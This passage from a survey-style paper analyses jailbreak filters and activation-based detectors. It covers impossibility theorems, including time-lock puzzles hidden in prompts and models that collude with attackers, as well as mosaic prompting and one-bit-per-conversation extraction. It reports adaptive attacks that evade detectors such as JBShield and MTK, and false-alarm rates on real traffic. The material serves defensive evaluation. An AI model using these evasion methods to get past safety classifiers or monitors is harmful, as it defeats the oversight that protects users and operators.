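- The model can apply any reversible code that a user describes.
- The user may know how to reverse the code, and the filter does not know which code the user has.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the recipient can decode it.

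Under these assumptions, a filter on the model's responses must either block everything or allow everything. Suppose the filter allows a text A and forbids a text B. Some reversible code turns B into A, so any copy of A might be an encoded copy of B, and the filter has to forbid A too. The same argument applies to every other text the filter allows.

The proof is valid, but its standard is very strict. A harmless sentence counts as forbidden merely because somebody might own a codebook in which it stands for something harmful. A user whose codebook already contained the whole forbidden text would not need the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a practical attacker has to choose a code without knowing the answer in advance. Text in such a code will often look like gibberish, which a filter could reject, though this would hinder people with legitimate uses for encoded text. Glukhov and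 colleagues also limit the theorem to filters that read the response without the prompt, whereas many external safety classifiers read both.

A more practical difficulty arises when a harmful whole consists of harmless parts. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each part eᵢ is permissible and S is the structure that combines them. Their example is a malicious program whose separate functions all have innocent uses. An attacker who requests each part in a new conversation, which they call mosaic prompting, can then assemble the whole. The filter may judge every text correctly and still fail, because the harm is not in any one of them. A careful human moderator who read one conversation at a time would fail in the same way.

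How much this matters depends on who already knows S. At one extreme, the parts are single letters, and an attacker who can arrange them into the forbidden text has learned nothing from the model. At the other, the attacker knows only roughly how the parts fit together, and the model supplies all the difficult parts. Glukhov and colleagues say the risk needs assessing case by case.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a worst case in which a filter permits only two different responses. The attacker uses one to stand for 0 and the other for 1, and extracts a forbidden text one bit per conversation. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations, and a filter on prompts would have to miss the unusual instructions every time. This shows that an attack exists, but a provider that monitored its accounts would almost certainly notice it. They recommend monitoring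 users and controlling access, as in other areas of computer security, instead of relying on a better classifier.

### A filter weaker than the model it guards

The theorem that has attracted the most attention comes from cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no prompt filter can work if it runs much faster than the model. They published a revised version as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

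The filter in this theorem may learn from examples and from querying the model, but once deployed it receives only the prompt. It must also let ordinary prompts through, since a filter that blocked everything would be trivially safe. The theorem's main assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but nobody else can solve it without a long computation.

In the standard design, from 1996, the creator picks two large primes p and q, publishes their product n and a random number r, and takes as the solution

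r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. Someone who does not know p and q has to square r, take the remainder and repeat, t times in all. Extra processors are no help, cryptographers believe, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The creator has a shortcut, which is to reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) first.

If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60. The slow route starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the slow route takes enormously more effort than the creator's method.

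Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle in the random choices a language model makes when it picks each token according to its probabilities. They represent ordinary users by such a model, G, whose prompts must vary enough to hold a puzzle. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, makes the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits, and uses those bits to make G's choices. The resulting prompt reads like any other from G. The guarded model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If a fast filter could distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones, it could also distinguish the puzzle from random bits without solving it, which the assumption rules out.

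The theorem starts with any model M and constructs a new one, M′, which behaves like M except that it looks for puzzles hidden in its prompts and obeys what it finds. Ordinary models do not do this. In their notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, who co-authored the theorem, Marinov and Fitzgerald state that it does not show an existing, honestly trained model to be open to jailbreaks. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result by presenting it as applying to any system that relies on filters. The theorem rules out a low-compute filter that works for every possible model, but one might still work for a particular model.

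In the first version of their paper, Ball and colleagues conceded that M′ behaves in a contrived way, but argued that weaknesses which once looked artificial have turned out to matter. Their example was a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that people had regarded as theoretical. The warning is reasonable, but one example cannot show how often this happens.

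The theorem applies only if the filter is much weaker than the model. Some gap looks realistic, since a filter as large as the model would add a lot of delay and cost. Marinov and Fitzgerald add that if the filter were as capable as the model, the operator could use it in the model's place, and would then have to make the filter itself safe. In the lecture's version, however, the theorem covers only filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^c, where t is the model's running time and c is some constant between 0 and 1. If c were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that took far fewer than a million. A classifier a hundredth of the model's size does not come close to that gap.

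The theorem's premise concerns only the steps a computer has to run one after another. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers runs thousands of passes in sequence, while a small classifier may run only one. So the premise probably fits reasoning models better than comparing the sizes of the model and the classifier would suggest.

Ball and colleagues also tried a much simpler version of the idea on two real filters, using 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts as written and between 66% and 88% when the researchers applied simple encodings. ShieldGemma, a small filter from Google, let through 79% as written and between 78% and 92% when encoded. These results support Wei and colleagues' warning about safeguards less capable than the model. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because a developer could train a filter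 to read simple encodings, but no training would help against a real time-lock puzzle.

Two variants of the theorem drop the requirement that the filter be weaker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key. In both, the attacker can defeat any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for a feasible computation. But the model has to cooperate with the attacker, so these variants are more relevant to sabotaged models than to ordinary jailbreaks.

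A further theorem covers filters that read responses, and it too allows the filter to be more powerful than the model. It assumes instead that harm emerges only through a long process that neither can compute. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. In most jailbreaks, by contrast, the user wants an answer they can read and use immediately. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in a response.

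They conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability, but the theorem shows only that filters using very little computation cannot protect every model. It leaves open whether a filter with resources equal to the model's could. It also doesn't estimate how much time or effort an attack on a real model would take. The attacker needs little computation in the construction, but only because M′ does the decoding. An attack on a deployed classifier might take minutes or months of expert work, and only trials can show how long.

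### Room on the permitted side

Against detectors that read activations, Zhang and colleagues make a less formal argument. They describe most such detectors as assuming a flat boundary between harmless prompts and jailbreaks, so that a prompt passes when

w·h(x, ℓ) + b < 0.

The inequality restricts only one of the 4,096 dimensions of a hidden state in Llama-2-7B, so the state can move along the 4,095 directions perpendicular to w without changing the score. Extra boundaries do not help much. SaP, another detector that Zhang and colleagues attacked, encloses the safe region with several flat boundaries, but even 50 would leave at least 4,046 directions that change none of the scores. An attacker with access to gradients can use this freedom to look for a prompt whose hidden state stays on the permitted side and that still gets a harmful answer.

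This makes such attacks plausible but does not prove that they exist. Attackers control only the prompt, and there may be no prompt that produces the hidden state they want. The prompt must also still convey the harmful request. If the detector measures the same features that the model needs to understand that request, the attacker cannot suppress them without spoiling it. Whether the features are the same is an empirical question, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues, SaP caught none of the attacks designed against it.

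The argument overstates the importance of the flat boundary, since a smooth curved one also leaves 4,095 directions along its surface at almost every point. MTK in a sense leaves even more room, because any small enough change in the hidden states leaves the order of a prompt's neighbours unchanged. It still resists informed attackers better, probably because it gives them no gradient to follow. If so, an attacker's chances depend more on how hard the search is than on the number of free directions, which shows only that there is somewhere to search.

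### Probes that read the model's own computation

Ball and colleagues assume a filter that receives only the prompt and cannot perform as much computation as the model. A linear probe on the guarded model does not fit this assumption, because it reads the results of the model's computation and adds very little of its own. If M′ solved the puzzle while processing the prompt, its activations would contain the decrypted request, and a probe at a later layer might find it. The proof does not rule this out, because two prompts that look alike to a fast filter can still produce very different activations. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model, and argue that auditors should have access to its weights.

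A probe that scores the prompt before the reply begins uses only the model's first pass over the prompt. If the model decodes a request later, in its written reasoning, the probe can detect the decoded version only if it keeps running while the model writes.

Even then, the probe computes only a weighted sum, and activations can contain information in forms that no weighted sum will detect. Someone building a malicious model could hide information this way deliberately. Nobody has done so in an honestly trained model, but an attacker who knows the probe's weights can still search for prompts that it scores as harmless. The cryptographic argument therefore doesn't apply to the probe, but the geometric one does. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyse methods that read internal representations, but they expected that guaranteeing the reliability of these methods could be hard.

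A later result gives some reason to do more computation on each prompt than a probe does. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares a defender who publishes a fixed model with one who can also compute after receiving the attacker's input. It describes a task on which the defender with extra computation succeeds and no fixed model with the same training budget does. The task is artificial and the proof needs several strong cryptographic assumptions, so the result shows only that such an advantage is possible. A probe whose weights the attacker knows is closer to the fixed model, while a classifier that reasons at length about each prompt is closer to the defender with extra computation but costs far more to run.

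Neither filters nor detectors would stop mosaic prompting, in which an attacker spreads harmless requests over separate conversations and combines the answers. The model's activations in each conversation may contain no sign of what the combined answers are for.

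## Experiments in which the attacker knows the defence

The geometric argument shows that an informed attacker has somewhere to search, but not how often the search succeeds. Researchers measure this by attacking the detector themselves, with access to its design and parameters. They had done this with image classifiers for years before jailbreak detectors existed. Their results explain why many security researchers distrust a defence that has been tested only against known attacks.

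### Detectors for altered images

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors of altered images and evaded all of them. They considered three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data.

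On images of handwritten digits, two of the detectors caught about 98% of attacks by zero-knowledge attackers. Attackers with perfect knowledge of the same two detectors succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more than with no detector. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against such attackers, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner also found that testing a detector with the obvious first attack often made it look much stronger than it was.

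Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified one way a weak defence can pass a demanding test. Many attacks use gradients to search for an input that gets past the defence. They fail if the defence makes the gradients missing, random or misleading, even though such an input may still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference whose designers claimed, without proof, that they withstood fully informed attackers. Seven relied on gradients being disrupted in this way. Attacks that worked around the disruption broke six of them completely and one partly.

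They also listed signs that an attack has got stuck. One is that attackers without access to gradients do better than attackers with access, who can use all the same methods. Another is that attacks don't succeed more often when the attacker is allowed to change the image more. If either sign appears, the result probably reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence.

Designers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they selected, even though almost all of them had already been tested against adaptive attacks. The designers of 12 defences accepted the results, and the designers of the other did not reply.

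Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those that had failed, but no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues therefore advised testers to start simply, design the attack around the particular defence, and check that the quantity the attack optimises tracks success. They also advised trying more than one search method, including methods that need no gradients.

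The pattern has recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Most of the 12 failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### Five jailbreak detectors against an informed attacker

Zhang and colleagues, who designed MTK, tested it and four earlier model-internal detectors against an attacker who had the model's weights and gradients and a full copy of the detector. They used two open models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, and set each detector's threshold on 200 harmless prompts to allow 5% false alarms. They then ran each detector on 500 other harmless prompts and on 500 attacks produced by a version of GCG adapted to that detector.

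An attack is useful only if the model gives a harmful answer and the detector misses the prompt. Zhang and colleagues estimated how often both happen as

joint evasion = attack success rate × (1 − TPR).

The table compares the results with each detector's TPR against standard GCG, which does not account for detectors. HSF is a small classifier that reads the model's last layer.

| Detector | TPR, standard GCG (Llama-2) | TPR, adapted GCG (Llama-2) | Joint evasion (Llama-2) | TPR, adapted GCG (Vicuna) | Joint evasion (Vicuna) |
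|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| Average of these four | 66% | 11% | 60% | 0% | 88% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

HiddenDetect's failure on Vicuna is the most convincing. It had separated standard GCG prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.954, but it caught essentially none of the adapted ones. The zeros for SaP, HSF and GradSafe in the Vicuna column are weaker evidence, because these defences had AUROCs of about 0.6 against standard GCG, not much better than guessing. On Llama-2, SaP and GradSafe did work against the standard attack but failed against the adapted one.

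The formula for joint evasion multiplies the rate of harmful answers by the rate of escaping detection. This gives the true joint rate only if the two are independent, and they may well not be. Against MTK on Llama-2, 72% of attacks got a harmful answer and 24% escaped detection, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. On Vicuna the range is 3% to 15%. For the four earlier detectors, the lowest possible joint rate is 39%, for HSF on Llama-2. MTK's advantage in this experiment is therefore real, even if its calculated rates of 17% on Llama-2 and 13% on Vicuna are less exact than they look.

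A bigger worry is that Zhang and colleagues designed the attack on their own method, although their attempt was serious. They built three versions and ran each on Llama-2 at nine settings that varied the weight given to evading the detector, with 1,000 rounds of optimisation per run. Joint evasion averaged about 7% and never exceeded 19%.

But some of the results suggest that the attacks were weak. MTK's score has no gradient, so all three versions optimised a substitute for it. In one version, raising the weight on evasion from its lowest setting raised the detection rate from 75% to 100%. An attack that tracked the detector's score properly should have lowered it. This looks like the fault that Tramèr and colleagues warned about, in which an attack optimises a bad proxy for success. In another version, the heaviest weight on evasion cut the detection rate to 29%, but the model then gave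 harmful answers to only 21% of the prompts. So attackers can evade MTK most of the time if they accept losing most of the harmful answers. Nobody has yet shown that they can both evade MTK and keep those answers, but three attacks by one team are little evidence that they can't.

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. The 17% success rate is therefore a minimum for what a fully informed attacker could achieve. It is also the rate for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would succeed at least once 61% of the time. Attempts at the same request probably tend to fail together, which would lower that figure. But an attacker with a private copy of the model and the detector can test every prompt in advance and submit only one that works, so the operator would never see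 the failures.

MTK may fail even against an attacker who doesn't know the defence. Tehabsim and colleagues chose to use only published attacks, with no access to the detector, and still found whole families of attack that it mostly missed.

### JBShield and its replacement

Outsiders have tested JBShield, a detector from 2025, more thoroughly than its designers did. It measures two signals in a model's activations, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), the designers reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B, even against a version of GCG adapted to the detector. They gave few details of that attack and had released no code for it, so others could not easily judge its strength.

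Derya and Sunar gave their attacker full access to the model and the JBShield detector, and allowed up to 600 rounds of optimisation for each of 100 harmful requests. Attacks that weakened the model's refusals but ignored the detector succeeded at most 6% of the time, because JBShield caught nearly all of them. Attacks that took the detector into account reached a success rate of 53.4%.

That percentage leaves out 12 requests for which the search never produced a candidate prompt. If those count as failures, which seems fairer to the defender, the attack succeeded on 47 of 100 requests. A simpler attack aimed only at the detector had a reported rate of 50%, but by the same count it also succeeded on 47. Derya and Sunar's final attack may therefore be no better than this earlier one, but either is enough to refute the claim of 0%.

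They then recalibrated JBShield with between 10 and 50 examples of each type of prompt, and attacked each version again. The attacks succeeded on 38 to 59 of 100 requests, and larger calibration sets did not steadily improve the defence. JBShield also has a second stage, which adjusts the model's activations when it detects either signal. With this stage running, the main attack still succeeded on 27 of 100 requests. The underlying weakness was that JBShield flagged a prompt only when both signals were high. In the main experiment, every candidate prompt evaded detection by bringing the other signal below its threshold, even though the jailbreaking signal stayed above its own.

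A designer can fix a fault in a decision rule, and Derya and Sunar tried to. Their replacement, RTV, takes 15 measurements of the model's refusal signal, at five token positions in each of three layers. It compares them with typical values for ordinary harmless prompts and for plainly harmful ones, and flags a prompt that resembles neither. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, RTV caught all 164 prompts they had collected from the attack on JBShield. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 81% of them.

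Two attacks on RTV used full knowledge of its measurements, calibration and threshold. The stronger one succeeded on 7% of requests. Attacking RTV took a reported average of 514.5 rounds of optimisation, 13 times the average of 39.6 needed to beat JBShield.

This comparison seems to overstate RTV's advantage. If the attack on JBShield used all 600 rounds on each of the 12 requests where it found nothing, as the procedure implies, the lower average must exclude those requests, because they alone would bring the average over 100 requests to 72. Including them gives about 107 rounds per request against JBShield, so RTV increases the number of rounds about fivefold. An attacker would probably care more about the number of rounds per success, which was about 230 against JBShield and about 7,350 against RTV, some 32 times as many. The few successes against RTV came quickly, after 181 rounds on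 average, while most of the other runs used all their rounds. A few requests seem to have been easy, and extra rounds of the same attack might not help much with the rest.

Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. To get an answer, the attacker has to suppress the model's refusal signal, and RTV checks for that disturbance. The results fit this explanation, since about 95% of the attempts got the model to comply and very few of those escaped detection. But Derya and Sunar tested only one model and wrote both attacks themselves. They also did not test an attacker who can alter the model's embeddings directly, although they cite earlier work in which such attackers beat similar detectors.

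RTV did worse against PAIR than in the test that produced the 7% figure, catching only 58% of 50 prompts. PAIR uses a language model to rephrase requests in natural prose, and needs neither gradients nor any knowledge of the detector. JBShield caught 77% of PAIR prompts, but it had examples of each attack type to work from. Some of the prompts that RTV missed may not have produced harmful answers. Still, an attacker who had read about RTV would surely start with natural prose, and the 7% figure covers only attackers who kept to GCG.

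### Whether a fully informed attacker is realistic

In all these experiments, the attacker knew far more than a typical user of a commercial chatbot. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) associates black-box attacks with commercial services such as ChatGPT, and white-box attacks with open models such as Llama. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes that attackers can send any prompt and see the outcome, but cannot see the model's weights or how its safety classifiers work.

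A fully informed attacker has their own copy of the model and could run it without the detector. They have a reason to beat the detector only if the hosted version offers something their copy lacks, such as access to a company's tools or data. Taken literally, then, the experiments on Llama and Vicuna describe a fairly rare attacker.

Nasr and colleagues give a different reason for assuming that the attacker knows the defence. They want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, and they follow a convention that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on cryptography. The tester assumes that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample computing power, so that a good result reflects the strength of the defence and not the limits of the attacker. Carlini and Wagner add the practical point that one strong test can cover all the weaker cases, because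 if the best possible attack with perfect knowledge fails, attacks with less knowledge will fail too.

Nasr and colleagues also argue that a defence is not secure in the way good cryptography is if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within a day. By that standard, the 32-fold increase in attack effort under RTV matters very little. A company that runs a chatbot might reasonably value that increase, because its attackers have limited time and most will move on to an easier target. Tests in which the attacker has full knowledge of the defence work well for refuting claims of robustness, as they did for JBShield, but they poorly predict how often a closed service will fail.

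Testing only uninformed attackers has the opposite defect. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses publicly circulating prompts, sent by an attacker who can only query the model and does not know which defence is in place. It argues that robustness against adaptive attacks does not excuse failure against ordinary ones. That is right, but passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. HiddenDetect caught 83% of standard GCG prompts on Llama-2, and a tester who stopped there would have thought it a fairly good detector.

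### What missing gradients and secrecy buy

A provider that keeps its weights private prevents attackers from running GCG directly on its model and from using the attacks that broke HiddenDetect and JBShield. The amount of protection depends on what attackers can do instead.

An attacker can first attack a substitute, or surrogate, model, which Xu and colleagues count among the ordinary tools of a black-box attacker. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker trained a copy of the detector on different data, attacked the copy, and used the results on the original. They report that these attacks worked too. But their attacker still had the image classifier itself, and both networks were tiny. An outsider would find it far harder to imitate a large language model together with a probe on its activations, and the studies of MTK and JBShield did not try it.

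The attacker's other option is to work directly with text. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching over wording instead. X-Teaming, which uses no gradients, easily got past GradSafe in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, so private weights gave no protection there. RTV had trouble with PAIR, which suggests that activation-based detectors can have the same problem. The attacker didn't know about the detector in either case, and a text-only attacker who did might do better still.

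Some detectors, such as MTK, also give attackers no gradient to use, even if they have the full code. This approach has a poor record in image classifiers. Six of the seven defences that relied on bad gradients in 2018 were completely broken, and one of the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 used a component designed to hide its gradients. Text may be harder to attack than images, because attackers have to change whole tokens and cannot make tiny changes, as they can to pixels. The lack of a gradient may have helped MTK keep joint evasion below 20% so far, in attacks by its own designers. It may not be the main reason, because RTV's score has a gradient and RTV still held an informed attacker to 7%. Both detectors combine measurements from several layers, but so does HiddenDetect, which collapsed under attack.

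The last possibility is to hide the detector. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defence that rewrites prompts, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of any defence, attackers who know that one is active, and attackers who know its exact rule. It reports tests against unaware attackers and makes no claim of robustness against those who know the rule. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest how much this knowledge could matter. Their two detectors of altered digits caught about 98% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about them, and none when the attacker knew how they worked.

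Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their designers believed, even against attackers who did not know they existed. Keeping only the parameters secret did not protect a detector when the attacker knew its type and could train a copy.

None of these studies measured how long a detector stays secret, which an operator would most want to know. Users can tell when a prompt has been blocked, and even the attackers in *DoubtProbe*, who see no internals, can use the outcomes to test guesses about what gets through. An operator can limit the number of guesses by watching for accounts that trigger many blocks, much as Glukhov and colleagues recommended. That would not catch an attacker who tests guesses on a substitute model and sends only the finished prompt.

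## Measurements of false alarms on ordinary users' prompts

When Zhang and colleagues compared detectors, half of their test prompts were attacks. On a public service nearly every prompt is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. A detector with a TPR of 90% catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges. If its FPR is 5%, it also flags about 500,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct, known as precision, is

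precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where π is the share of exchanges that are harmful. Here precision is 0.018%, or about one correct flag in 5,600. Lowering the FPR to 0.05% leaves about 5,000 false alarms for the same 90 catches, and still fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the FPR would have to be about 0.0009%, or nine false alarms per million harmless exchanges.

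Precision depends just as much on how common attacks are. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, a detector with an FPR of 5% would also have a precision of just under 2%. A provider can only estimate the share of exchanges that are harmful, since it doesn't know which attacks its detector missed.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does with the flag. An FPR of 5% may be acceptable if a flag only sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate check. If a flag blocks the reply, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts in a day has a 64% chance of at least one block that day, assuming false alarms occur at random. With an FPR of 0.05%, the chance is 1%.

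### Thresholds that slip on real traffic

The FPR in these calculations is the rate on live traffic, but developers often set thresholds using whatever harmless prompts they have available. To measure how much this matters, Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe on four open chat models, along with a perplexity filter that examines a prompt in short stretches. Their curated harmless prompts came from Dolly, a collection of instructions that people wrote for training models. Their real traffic came from ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts that users sent to chatbots.

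Each method's threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms on 200 Dolly prompts. At those thresholds, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. The probe, GradSafe and the perplexity filter also exceeded 5% on all four models. HiddenDetect stayed closest to 5% and fell below it on Mistral, where it caught only 3.7% of attacks.

| Detector | False alarms on ToxicChat, threshold from Dolly (range over four models) | Attacks caught at that threshold (Llama-2) | Attacks caught at 5% on real traffic (Llama-2) | Attacks caught at 1% on real traffic (Llama-2) |
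|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 12.2% to 17.4% | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The detection rates in the table are averages over twelve families of published attacks. MTK's original threshold flagged nearly a quarter of harmless prompts from real users. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead brought its false positive rate back down to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

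Tehabsim and colleagues checked other explanations for the extra false alarms. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most of the measured rates were higher. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms, so the number of prompts was not the main problem. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few disguised attacks among the supposedly harmless prompts were not the main problem either.

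MTK and the probe did worse partly because they also use Dolly prompts as reference data. They therefore score other Dolly prompts as unusually safe, which lowers the threshold. GradSafe and the perplexity filter also did worse, despite having no Dolly prompts in their reference data, so Dolly's written instructions probably also differ from real chat in ways that affect the scores.

An operator can fix this fault by setting the threshold on its own traffic. Thresholds transferred fairly well, though not exactly, between ToxicChat and WildChat, so real prompts from a different service may be a better starting point than a curated set. Even with a correct threshold, however, the detector catches few attacks at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

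### Attacks that a good average hides

Tehabsim and colleagues found that no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average at the stricter setting of 1%. The linear probe on Llama-3 achieved that figure. On the same model, MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught 17.4% of attacks. The linear probe caught more than MTK on three of the four models at this setting.

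Zhang and colleagues found a similar decline for MTK on GCG prompts alone. It caught 93% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. Even the 0.1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms a day on the imagined service.

Some near-total failures don't show up in the averages. The clearest involve SAA, the family of template-and-suffix attacks discussed earlier. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA, but it caught only one SAA prompt in 500 when the threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

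Both figures can be right because the SAA prompts have very similar scores. If every attack in a family had the same score, the family's AUROC would equal the share of harmless prompts that score lower. MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama-2 was 0.942, which would mean that 5.8% of harmless prompts score higher than the attacks. A threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts would lie just above the attacks' score and miss all of them, while one that flagged 6% would catch them all.

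When Tehabsim and colleagues loosened the detection threshold on Llama-2, the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, and detection of the SAA jailbreak rose from 11.4% to 100%. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, that change would add about 220,000 false alarms a day.

The published SAA prompts all contain the same request, which might by itself explain why their scores cluster. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. The suffix keeps MTK from detecting most of these attacks on both models, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

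At an FPR of 1%, the perplexity filter, a much cruder method than the internal detectors, caught every SAA prompt on three models and a quarter of them on Vicuna. No internal detector caught more than 10% on any model. The filter measures how improbable a text is, and the SAA suffix is improbable. Most of the other attack families use fluent text, though, and the filter's average detection rate over all twelve was at most 17.1%, so it could usefully supplement an internal detector but not replace one.

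Detectors also missed attacks other than SAA. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt but only about one in nine from AutoDAN and one in eight from DrAttack, two other published attacks. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for some sizeable family of prompts but caught under 20% of that family at the 5% setting. Without SAA, the count is still nine, mostly because of a family of requests translated into Zulu.

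HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama-3, meaning it usually scored harmless prompts as more suspicious than attacks. Changing the threshold can't fix this ranking. By contrast, MTK could catch SAA on Llama-2 if the operator accepted more false alarms.

None of these attackers adapted to the detector, so it would probably catch fewer attacks from an informed attacker. Even an uninformed attacker can try several published methods and needs only one to get through, so the lowest detection rate for any family matters more than the average. However, the rates count attack prompts rather than harmful answers, because Tehabsim and colleagues found the available labels of harm unreliable, and some of the missed prompts may not have produced harmful answers. The averages are also rough, because three of the twelve families are variants of one attack, with between 19 and 44 prompts each.

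### Adding examples of a missed attack

An operator who finds that a detector misses SAA would naturally add SAA prompts to its reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK by replacing 200 of its 800 harmful reference prompts with SAA prompts not used for testing, and they reset the threshold to 5%. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts.

On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Vicuna, SAA detection rose from 1.1% to 100% and the average for the others fell from 56.3% to 49.2%. The control changed little on either model, so the SAA examples seem responsible for both the gain and the loss. On Llama-2, SAA detection rose from 4.0% to 70.6%. Detection of the other families fell by about five points, but it fell as much in the control, so that loss cannot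 be attributed to the SAA examples.

For Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. The control lowered that average only to 41.7%.

Such side effects are possible because MTK's ranks depend on all the reference prompts, so adding harmful examples changes the ranks of harmless prompts as well as attacks. The detector then relearns what counts as normal and gets a new threshold. An operator who checked only the family they had tried to fix would have seen a good result on Llama-3 and Vicuna and missed the side effects.

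Detection also varied with the random choice of reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with 50 random seeds, which determine the reference prompts among other things. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, while the average AUROC barely changed. SAA detection varied just as widely when they redrew only the reference prompts. Every draw missed at least 80% of some sizeable attack family.

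The seeds in MTK's published release gave the highest average AUROC of any draw on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about why, but someone who installed MTK with a fresh draw should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones. Three badly formatted entries in the reference data also noticeably improved the AUROC for SAA on Llama-2, apparently by accident.

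These experiments suggest that part of the unevenness is built into this detector, since improving its coverage of one attack can reduce its coverage of others. They do not establish this for detectors in general, because Tehabsim and colleagues made these replacements only on MTK, and a probe or a text classifier learns from its examples differently.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

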